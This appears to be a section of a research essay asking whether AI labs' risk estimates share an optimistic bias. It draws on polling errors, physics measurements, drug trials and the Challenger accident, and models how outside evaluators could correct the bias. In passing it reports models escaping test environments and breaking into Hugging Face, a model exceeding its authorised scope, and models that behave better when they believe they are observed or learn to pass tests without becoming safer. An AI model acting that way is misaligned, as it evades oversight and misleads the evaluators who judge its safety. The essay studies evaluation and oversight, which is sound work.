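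After 2016, reviewers suspected that some polls had gone wrong by not adjusting for respondents' education. By 2020, 92% of the state polls that described their adjustments included education, but the error was larger than before. Clinton and colleagues ruled out several other causes, including late changes of mind and Trump supporters lying to interviewers. Although they knew the election result, they concluded that they could not identify the cause of the shared error from the available data, because no poll recorded how the people who didn't answer had voted.

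*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a later review by the same association, gives the errors of national presidential polls since 2000. In its more comprehensive dataset, the 2020 error is 3.7 points instead of 3.9. A positive figure means the polls overstated the Democrats' margin.

| Election | Average error with its direction | Average size of error |
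|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | 3.9 |
| 2004 | +1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | 2.6 |

In 2024 the two columns are almost equal, which means that nearly all of the national polls' error was in the same direction, so pooling 60 results from 36 firms could not cancel it.

Over the seven elections, the errors average only +0.3, but the last three are all positive. Pasek and colleagues say it is unclear whether this reflects a lasting change in polling or something temporary, since Trump was a candidate in all three. This matters for correcting the polls, because subtracting the previous election's error would have about halved the size of the error in 2024, from +2.5 to −1.2, but increased it in 2016, from +1.0 to +4.0. It is hard to distinguish shared bias from correlated noise even with a public result every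 four years.

The 2024 polls also agreed unusually closely. Within the swing states, the standard deviation of their margins was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Pasek and colleagues tested whether firms had adjusted their figures to match earlier polls and found no sign of it. They think firms had adopted more similar methods, and they warn that such similarity "can amplify shared blind spots". The polls were also more accurate than in 2020, so closer agreement did coincide with a smaller shared error. But a common method can bring polls closer together and still leave a large shared error. Adjusting more than fifty samples from the raw data of 24 firms to the same demographic targets cut their standard deviation from 7.6 points to 4.0, yet they still overstated the Democrats' margin by 5.5 points on average.

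Polls from Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024. Pasek and colleagues suggest that these firms may publish figures friendlier to Republicans in most years, which helps only when other polls lean towards the Democrats. In 2022, when the polls had no such lean, these firms had no advantage. A bias in the opposite direction can improve an average, but it is hard to know beforehand when it will.

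### Measurements of physical constants

Physicists measure constants such as the speed of light repeatedly and with growing precision, so later values can stand in for the true values when checking earlier ones. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) did this for historical measurements and recommended values in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*. They used a surprise index, the share of 98% intervals that miss the true value, which should be about 2%. They found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors, much as people in psychological studies tend to be overconfident.

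*Not Normal* (2016) examines how well repeated measurements of many quantities agree. Repetition can make statistical uncertainty as small as one likes, but large disagreements usually come from unforeseen systematic effects. According to the University of Toronto's summary, *Certainty with complex scientific research an unachievable goal*, anomalous results were up to 100,000 times more common than expected.

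Measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941, which Isaac describes in *Escape from Zanzibar*, are an example of a shared error. In 1935 Pease and Pearson published the result of a rotating-mirror experiment that the physicist Albert Michelson had begun. They based it on almost 3,000 observations and reported it as more precise than any earlier result. Anderson and Hüttel then used a different method, which compares light sent along two paths of different lengths. NIST, the US standards institute, now lists the value as exactly 299,792.458 km/s.

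| Measurement | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty (km/s) | Shortfall (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 | 18 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 | 21 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 | 21 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 | 16 |

The four values lie within 5 km/s of one another, and all are at least 16 km/s too low, so no mean, median or choice among them could have come within 16 km/s of the truth. Their average is 299,773 km/s, which is 19.5 km/s too low. A standard error based only on their scatter would be about 1.2 km/s, one-sixteenth of the actual error.

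Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values, was impressed by the agreement between methods and in 1942 recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. The true value differs from his by about four times that uncertainty. Birge also contributed to the overconfidence by assigning the 1935 experiment an uncertainty of ±6 km/s after separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The standard deviation of all the observations was 13.3 km/s, which would have put the true value about 1.4 standard deviations from the experiment's result.

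Wartime radar helped expose the error. British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that Birge's value produced systematic discrepancies, and that a higher value removed most of them. In the United States, Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between radar distances and distances surveyed on the ground. After checking his equipment and calculations, he used the surveyed distances to calculate the speed of light, and published a value of 299,792.4 km/s in 1949.

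In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results that six investigators had obtained by four completely different methods. The results had agreed about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied, and nobody would have expected their systematic errors all to go in the same direction by roughly the same amount. Birge thought that an experimenter with a precise new apparatus at first gets results far from the accepted value, looks for the faults responsible, and stops looking once the result is close to it. The accepted value then acts as a common cause of error, even among people who share no equipment and have nothing to gain from the answer.

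## Do the labs share an optimism because each gains from proceeding?

Unlike the physicists who measured the speed of light too low, a lab that estimates the risk of its own next release gains from a low figure. The release brings revenue and standing, and a delay may give both to a competitor. The leading labs all have this incentive, so if it affects their estimates at all, it probably pushes them in the same direction. Pooling the estimates would not remove that shared bias.

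### Four ways to an optimistic estimate

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. People can do this sincerely, and small distortions can add up to a large bias. Suppose a lab bases its estimate on twenty findings, each of which raises or lowers the odds of a catastrophe by some factor, and its staff set every factor 8% too low. Few reviewers would object to any single factor, but 0.92 to the twentieth power is about 0.19, so the final odds come out about five times too low, the same bias as in the running example.

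A lab deliberately understates risk when it publishes a lower estimate than the one it believes, to reassure customers or to stay within its own safety policy.

Self-selection can produce optimism even if nobody starts out biased. Bostrom and colleagues raise it as a problem with letting only capable agents vote. Some agents lack the means to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea earlier and stopped developing the means, so a vote without them leans towards going ahead. To see how large the effect could be, suppose many would-be founders consider a step with a true risk of 5%. Their errors in log-odds average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent. Only those who put the risk below 2% go on to build a lab, which is about 17% of them. The average error of that group is

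−φ(0.95)/Φ(−0.95) = −1.48,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The founders who go ahead therefore understate the odds 4.4-fold on average, and their estimates centre on 1.2%. If they later make fresh estimates whose errors correlate at only 0.5 with their early ones, the average error halves to −0.74, which is still a twofold understatement.

Departures can have a similar effect. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". But if the most worried tenth of a lab's staff left, the average view of the rest would move by only about 0.2 standard deviations of staff opinion. Worried people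 also join labs. The same week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, joined OpenAI's board.

Repeated testing can mislead a lab even if it reads each result correctly. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and a lab starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. If the model passes the first time, that chance falls to 5%. Now suppose the lab tests the model up to five times, patching it after each failure, but the patches don't reduce the danger. A dangerous model then has a 67% chance of eventually passing and a safe one almost always passes, so a model that passes has a 14% chance of being dangerous. A lab that considered only the last test would still report 5%. If the patches taught the model to do well on the test without making it safer,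 the actual chance would be higher than 14%.

The sharp fall in sandbox-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 could reflect a real improvement, training on similar scenarios, or both. Anthropic's percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

If every lab published exactly what it believed, deliberate understatement would disappear, but motivated reasoning and self-selection would remain. A lab can honestly report a belief that motivated reasoning has distorted, and the people left out by self-selection have no estimate in the pool. Repeated testing would also still bias the pool if labs reported only the final pass, but readers could correct for it if labs also reported how many attempts they made and what they changed between them.

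### Drug trials

Pharmaceutical companies often pay for the trials used to judge whether their products are effective. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. A ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

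| Feature of the study | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

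If half of the independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of the sponsored ones did. That is a shift of 0.55 in log-odds, about a third of the bias in the running example. The comparison is rough, because the review counts favourable studies and doesn't measure the error in risk estimates.

The reviewers found that the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment, and no different on the other standard checks. They concluded that an industry bias exists which those checks can't explain. Outsiders who audited labs' testing procedures could likewise approve every procedure and miss a bias. Results and conclusions also agreed less in the sponsored studies, which matters here because a lab's rating of "low" is a conclusion that somebody draws from test results.

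There are two reasons for caution. A company may mainly sponsor trials of products that already look promising, in which case some of the favourable results are correct. Also, the outcome most similar to a lab's risk estimate is harms, for which the review had only four papers and a confidence interval wide enough to include bias in either direction. Lundh and colleagues rated that evidence as very low quality.

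### The Challenger shuttle

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. The gap between the extremes is 6.9 in log-odds, more than four times the shared bias of 1.61 in the running example.

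Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000 it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
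| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Averaging the last three in log-odds gives about 1 in 6,700, roughly a hundredth of the independent engineer's figure. Pooling only the insiders' estimates would have kept whatever optimism they shared. But the independent engineer may have been too pessimistic. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that is 26% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 7% if it was 2 in 100. NASA kept improving the engines after 1986, so this record isn't a clean test of the engineer's figure, but it is a reason not to assume the figure was right.

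The Marshall engineers also worked for NASA and presumably wanted the shuttle to fly, yet their risk estimate was more than 300 times higher than management's. So an organisation's interest doesn't determine the estimates of everyone in it. It could matter a great deal whether a lab's pooled estimate comes from the people who test the model or the people responsible for releasing it.

Feynman left open whether NASA's management believed its own claims about the shuttle's reliability. He wrote that management exaggerated that reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for internal or external use. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he said the agency had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. The distinction determines the remedy for a pool, because requiring managers to report honestly would stop only deliberate exaggeration.

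NASA managers also kept their estimate despite contrary evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". AI labs have no comparable count of past catastrophes, so their estimates depend even more on judgment.

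NASA weakened its safety rules for the engines as problems appeared. The original rule seems to have allowed an engine to fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failure. NASA then applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Cracks appeared in the turbine blades of one pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that ran at least as long had seventeen cracked blades between them. Eventually they argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

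This resembles repeated testing, except that the standard changes instead of the product. Each change had a technical argument behind it, and several engineers could have accepted every argument in good faith. Something similar happened with the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets before a seal failed and the shuttle was destroyed. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

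### What lab staff and outsiders say about AI

The most direct test of shared optimism would be to ask lab staff and independent experts the same question about the risk of the same step. No survey does quite that, and the closest ones find small or mixed differences between the two groups.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, with 4,260 responses from published AI researchers, collected in mid-2024. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits an optimism linked to employers. They were also less likely to name environmental harm as their main worry. But only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that this share was the same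 in academia and industry. Only a minority of respondents worked in firms, probably few of them at a leading lab, and the response rate was 7.6%. The question about greatest worries also didn't measure how probable respondents thought a catastrophe was.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who regularly answer forecasting questions, includes key technical staff at frontier AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Those early forecasts covered AI's progress and effects on society, not catastrophes. The panel did forecast catastrophes in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), but the published summary gave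 no breakdown by employer.

Some people at the labs give strikingly high figures in public. The next table compares two of them with estimates from other groups. The figures for AI researchers come from a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a comparison for its Harvard audience. The figures for 272 international experts come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

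| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | Mean 50.5% |
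| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030, if progress is rapid | Median 1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same by 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Each of 18 risks causes, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% |

Hubinger and Amodei are clearly not more optimistic than the typical AI researcher. Outsiders aren't all pessimistic either. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave much lower estimates of catastrophic risks than the subject experts did.

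But the rows describe different events over different periods, and the outside estimates alone differ from one another by more than a fivefold bias would produce. Self-selection can also raise estimates as well as lower them, since people who attend an event about existential risk, like the Harvard audience, probably worry about it already.

The public risk figures from lab leaders also cover the whole future of AI, including what rivals and criminals might do, while a pool would estimate the risk of one step, such as a model release. If a 10% risk over a decade were spread evenly over 200 major releases, each release would carry a risk of about 0.05%. A lab leader could therefore consistently believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that her next model is not, and still be too optimistic about that model.

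The high figures do weaken the self-selection argument. Founders weigh benefits and rivalry as well as risk when they decide whether to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that labs that fear catastrophe race anyway because they are stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would lose by stopping alone. In his introduction to a podcast about long, off-the-record interviews with frontier lab researchers, Qureshi lists motives that include genuine optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable and the hope of building a worthy successor to humanity. People who build despite a high estimate don't lower the pooled estimate, though they may be willing to accept a risk that others would refuse.

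Low estimates in industry might instead come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. An engineer at a lab might rate the risk low because she has never studied the arguments, and a university researcher who hadn't studied them would do the same. If these low estimates are wrong, the labs would still be biased, but changing their incentives wouldn't remove the bias.

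Better evidence would not be hard to collect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to employees of AI companies, academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. A survey of the same groups about the catastrophic risk from one named model would show whether insiders give lower estimates than outsiders, though not which group was right.

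### Ratings, incidents and pauses

Later events give some information about the labs' published ratings. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in June and raised the rating to "low" after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. One of those incidents had already gone unnoticed for months by the time of the June rating.

None of this shows that the June rating was wrong. A model can break into a company's systems during a badly configured test without coming near a catastrophe, and many such break-ins could happen even if the chance of catastrophe is "very low". The incident is still evidence about that chance. If a model with a high catastrophic risk is twice as likely to break in as one with a low risk, a break-in doubles the odds that the risk is high, for example from 1:4 to 1:2.

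The direction of many such revisions could reveal a bias even if nobody learns the true risk. An estimator who uses her evidence properly can't predict which way her next revision will go, because if she expected to raise her estimate tomorrow, she should raise it today. Upward and downward revisions should therefore balance in the long run. If the labs often raised their ratings of models they had already assessed and seldom lowered them, that would suggest they had started too low. Anthropic's one step from "very low" to "low" is far too little evidence of such a pattern, and it partly concerns newer and more capable models.

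The incidents also raise the question of whether the ratings cover internal use. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argues in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, that models inside the labs have often not gone through much safety testing and may run with safeguards off. Published evaluations may then not represent how the labs use the models. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, though Chan did not tie his criticism to a particular case. Switching safeguards off can be a reasonable way to measure a model's capabilities. But if a lab rates a model with safeguards on and then runs it without them, the rating will understate the risk of internal use, and every lab that does this will err in the same direction.

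Several events in 2026 are evidence against the view that labs always find a reason to proceed. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training twice within three months, the second time after another agent escaped its test environment. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. More than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

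Shelving a finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of caution than any statement. But an optimistic lab will also stop when the evidence is bad enough. If a lab understates the odds fivefold and stops when it estimates the risk at 1%, the true risk will on average be 4.8%. Occasional pauses show that a lab does not ignore danger altogether, but they are fully consistent with a fivefold bias. OpenAI's second pause also followed an escape, and it is easier to admit a risk after something has gone wrong.

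The letter shows that many insiders worry about the pace of AI. But the signers aren't necessarily the people who write the risk ratings, and an employee can want the whole industry to slow down while believing that her own employer's next model is safe.

Critics have accused the labs of the opposite bias, exaggerating danger to make their products seem powerful. Axios reports that after Hubinger wrote in support of Coxon that people at Anthropic really believed AI could kill everyone, many observers called the post a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios points out that prominent AI researchers have expressed similar fears for years, which makes a sales tactic a less convincing explanation.

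Even if the critics were right, the two biases could coexist. A lab may gain both from a reputation for building extraordinarily powerful technology and from a low risk rating for the model it wants to release next month. Its public statements would then tend to overstate the risk of AI in general, while its estimates for particular steps would tend to understate their risk. A pool would use the estimates for particular steps, so lab leaders' public alarm is weaker evidence about the pool's bias than it first seems.

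### When rivals judge the step

All of this assumes that a lab gains when the step goes ahead. In a pool, however, most of the estimates for any one step would come from labs that aren't taking it. When Lab A wants to release a model, Labs B to E may gain customers if the release is blocked. They have a reason to overstate the risk, and their bias could offset Lab A's.

The offset needs only a modest exaggeration, because there are four rivals and one proposer. Suppose Lab A understates the odds of its own step fivefold, a bias of −1.61, and each rival has a bias of r. The average bias is

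(−1.61 + 4r)/5,

which is zero when r is 0.40, meaning that each rival overstates the odds about 1.5-fold. The table shows where the pooled estimate would centre, for a true risk of 5%.

| Bias of each rival | Pooled risk centres on |
|---|---|
| Understates the odds fivefold, like Lab A | 1.0% |
| Understates the odds twofold | 2.1% |
| None | 3.7% |
| Overstates the odds 1.5-fold | 5.0% |
| Overstates the odds fivefold | 12% |

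The objection has force because even unbiased rivals would remove most of the error that Lab A introduces. The 2025 cross-tests between OpenAI and Anthropic show that competitors can be willing to criticise one another, although neither lab was deciding whether the other could proceed.

Whether rivals would overstate the risk of Lab A's model depends on how a harsh rating would affect them later. A rival that calls a test result too dangerous for Lab A will find it hard to argue that the same result is acceptable for itself. Suppose a lab that has to stop loses sales worth 1 unit, which the other four labs split equally, gaining 0.25 each. Suppose also that a harsh rating raises by q the chance that the others will later stop the rater's own step, which would lose the rater 1 unit. A harsh rating is then profitable only if q is below 0.25. If half of Lab A's customers wait for its model instead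 of switching, the limit falls to 0.125.

With only two labs, each could gain as much as 1 unit from stopping the other, so the incentive to exaggerate would be much stronger. As more labs join the pool, each gains less from stopping another, and its interest in lenient precedents becomes relatively more important. This is an unwelcome side effect of adding labs, separate from the limits on averaging.

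Precedents should matter most when the labs are at a similar level and expect to take the same kind of step soon, under the same tests and thresholds. They would also matter if a finding against one model made customers or regulators wary of all the labs. In those conditions the four rivals have much the same interest as Lab A, and the shared optimism returns. But a lab well behind the leader could gain from a strict ruling on capabilities that its own models won't reach for a year or more, by which time the rules may have changed. The rivals' biases could therefore differ in size and even in direction, and they would cancel exactly only by luck.

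The offset would be weaker still if rivals relied on Lab A's evidence. Lab A knows its own model best and has probably run most of the tests, so rivals may start from its figure. If each rival gives Lab A's estimate and its own judgment equal weight in log-odds, the rival's judgment would have to overstate the odds elevenfold to make the pooled average accurate. Rivals who could test the model themselves would depend less on Lab A, so a smaller exaggeration would be enough.

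Exaggeration by rivals could also do harm if any one lab could block a step. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic judgment decides. Suppose a step has a true risk of 0.3%, the agreed limit is 1%, and five unbiased labs make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A single lab would wrongly object 11% of the time, but at least one of the five would object 45% of the time. If four rivals overstated the odds 1.5-fold, at least one of the four would object 61% of the time. Averaging limits the influence of any one rival, so it handles strategic exaggeration better than a veto does.

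To look for these incentives, all five labs could rate every proposed step, including their own, and compare each lab's rating of its own step with its rivals' ratings. A persistent gap would show that proposers and rivals lean differently, but not which side was nearer the truth. If all five were equally lenient towards every step to protect the precedent, the comparison would show no gap.

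## What would raise the ceiling, if more labs do not?

In the running example, adding labs can never raise the effective number above 1.67, and it does not reduce the optimism they share. Someone who makes different mistakes from the labs can help more. The obvious candidate is an outside estimator, a person or organisation that assesses the risk but gains nothing if the step goes ahead.

### What one outsider adds

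Suppose an outsider is exactly as accurate as one lab, and her errors are unrelated to the labs' errors. Leave the shared bias aside for the moment. The best way to combine two unbiased estimates with unrelated errors is to weight each by one over its variance. The precision of the result, meaning one over its variance, is then the sum of the two precisions. The average of the five labs has a variance of 0.68, so adding the outsider gives

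1/0.68 + 1/1 = 2.47.

A single lab has a precision of 1, so 2.47 is also the new effective number, up from 1.47. One outsider therefore adds more than an unlimited number of further labs could. Her estimate needs 40% of the weight to have this effect. If the labs gave it the same weight as each of their own, the effective number would rise only to 2.0.

A second outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with everyone else's would raise the effective number to 3.47. If her errors correlated at 0.6 with the first outsider's, perhaps because the two trained in the same organisation, the effective number would reach only 2.72.

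The shared bias strengthens the case for including an outsider. If the labs understate the odds fivefold and an unbiased outsider receives weight w, the pool's bias in log-odds is −1.61 × (1 − w). The table gives the result for a true risk of 5%.

| Weight on the outsider | Biased pool centres on | Root mean squared error, fivefold bias | Root mean squared error, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.81 | 0.82 |
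| One sixth | 1.4% | 1.52 | 0.71 |
| One half | 2.3% | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Three quarters | 3.4% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| All | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Half the weight is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know whether the labs are biased, because it does well in both columns. If the labs proceed at any pooled risk below 1%, this weighting also cuts the chance that they wrongly take the 5% step from 48% to about 10%.

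The outsider can be less precise than a lab. An average of infinitely many biased labs has a mean squared error of 2.59 + 0.6 = 3.19, so an unbiased outsider is more accurate if the standard deviation of her error is below √3.19, or about 1.79 times a lab's. At that limit, her estimate of a 5% risk would fall between 0.9% and 24% about two times in three.

### How independent the evaluators are

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and covers the assessment of safety practices. An auditor can confirm that a lab follows its own procedures without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so the pledge alone wouldn't add an outside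 estimate to the pool.

Evaluators also need the labs' permission to see a model before its release, and the labs decide how much time they get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

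As a simple model, suppose that an evaluator with 20 days would be as accurate as a lab, and that her error variance is inversely proportional to her time. With four days, her variance is 5 and her standard deviation 2.24, so on her own she would be less accurate than a pool of infinitely many biased labs, whose root mean squared error is 1.79. Adding her to the biased five-lab pool with 40% of the weight would still cut its root mean squared error from 1.81 to 1.41.

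The effect of money and goodwill on evaluators is harder to model. METR discloses that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their non-public models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. If wanting to keep access led an evaluator to take on half of the labs' bias, a pool that gave her half the weight would centre on 1.6% instead of 2.3%.

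A newer arrangement places evaluators inside the lab. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Dario Amodei has proposed "employee-like access" for outside teams that check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments. The article also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial arrangement with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

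Embedding improves an evaluator's information but may also expose her to the lab's way of thinking. Suppose an outsider who works from public material has no bias and an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, while embedded access would bring the standard deviation down to 0.8. She is more accurate inside the lab as long as the bias she picks up there is smaller than

√(1.5² − 0.8²) = 1.27,

a 3.6-fold understatement of the odds. That is about four fifths of the labs' own bias in the running example. So access is probably worth a moderate loss of independence, though a firm that depends on the lab for other business could plausibly lose more than that.

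Outside evaluators may also share errors with the labs for technical reasons. They use many of the same benchmarks and testing methods, and Irregular, whose faulty scenario affected four labs, was an outside tester. If an outsider's errors correlate at 0.3 with each lab's, adding her estimate to those of the five labs raises their effective number to 1.83, compared with 2.47 if her errors were uncorrelated with theirs. Above a correlation of about 0.42, adding her helps less than adding an unlimited number of labs would. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, an idea that Rubio-Licht says grew out of an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Common tests would make the labs' results easier to compare, but if everyone relied on one body's tests, any flaw in them would affect the outsiders' estimates too.

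Some errors would remain even if testers were perfectly independent. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves better under test, every tester's estimate will be too low. If this halved the odds that both labs and outsiders reported, full reliance on the outsider would give an estimate centred on 2.6% instead of 5%. It is debatable how serious the problem is today. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

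### Whether the labs use what outsiders find

Outsiders could also improve the pool indirectly, if the labs revised their own estimates in response to outside findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. It collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classed 211 as adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

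For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a model change or an access restriction, and attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%. The researchers documented some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 findings, and the action was binding in only one case.

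So we can't assume that the labs' risk estimates already reflect what outsiders have found. An outsider who only advises the labs may have almost no influence on the pooled figure, which is a reason to give her estimate its own weight. Weighting alone would not be enough, though. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without supporting measures, including measurement standards and an obligation to fix deficiencies.

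### Outsiders who lean towards alarm

An outside estimator gains nothing from a release but can still be biased. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety evaluators, and an evaluator who finds a problem usually attracts more attention than one who finds nothing.

The selection effect among evaluators could be as large as the one among founders. Suppose many people estimate the risk of a step whose true risk is 5%, and only those whose estimates exceed 12% go into evaluation. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the people selected overstate the odds 4.4-fold on average, and their estimates centre on 19%. If they later make fresh estimates whose errors correlate at only 0.5 with the early ones, the new estimates centre on 10%.

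Pooling these fresh estimates half and half with those of labs that understate the odds fivefold would bring the centre to 3.3%, closer to the truth than unbiased outsiders would bring it. Pooling them the same way with unbiased labs' estimates would bring it to 7.1%. An observer can't tell from the figures which case she is in. If outsiders report much higher odds than labs, the labs may be optimistic, the outsiders alarmist, or both, because the gap measures only the difference between the two biases.

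The gap is still useful if she is confident about the direction of each group's bias. If labs tend to understate the risk and outsiders tend to overstate it, the truth probably lies between their typical answers. With labs centred on 1% and outsiders on 10%, that range is wide, but the labs' estimates alone could not have supplied it. The reasoning fails if the outsiders have absorbed the labs' optimism, because both groups' estimates could then be too low.

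### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying the labs' safety claims, because those claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She thinks third parties should investigate open questions about the risk and publish as much as possible of the data behind their conclusions. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could make the hard judgments themselves.

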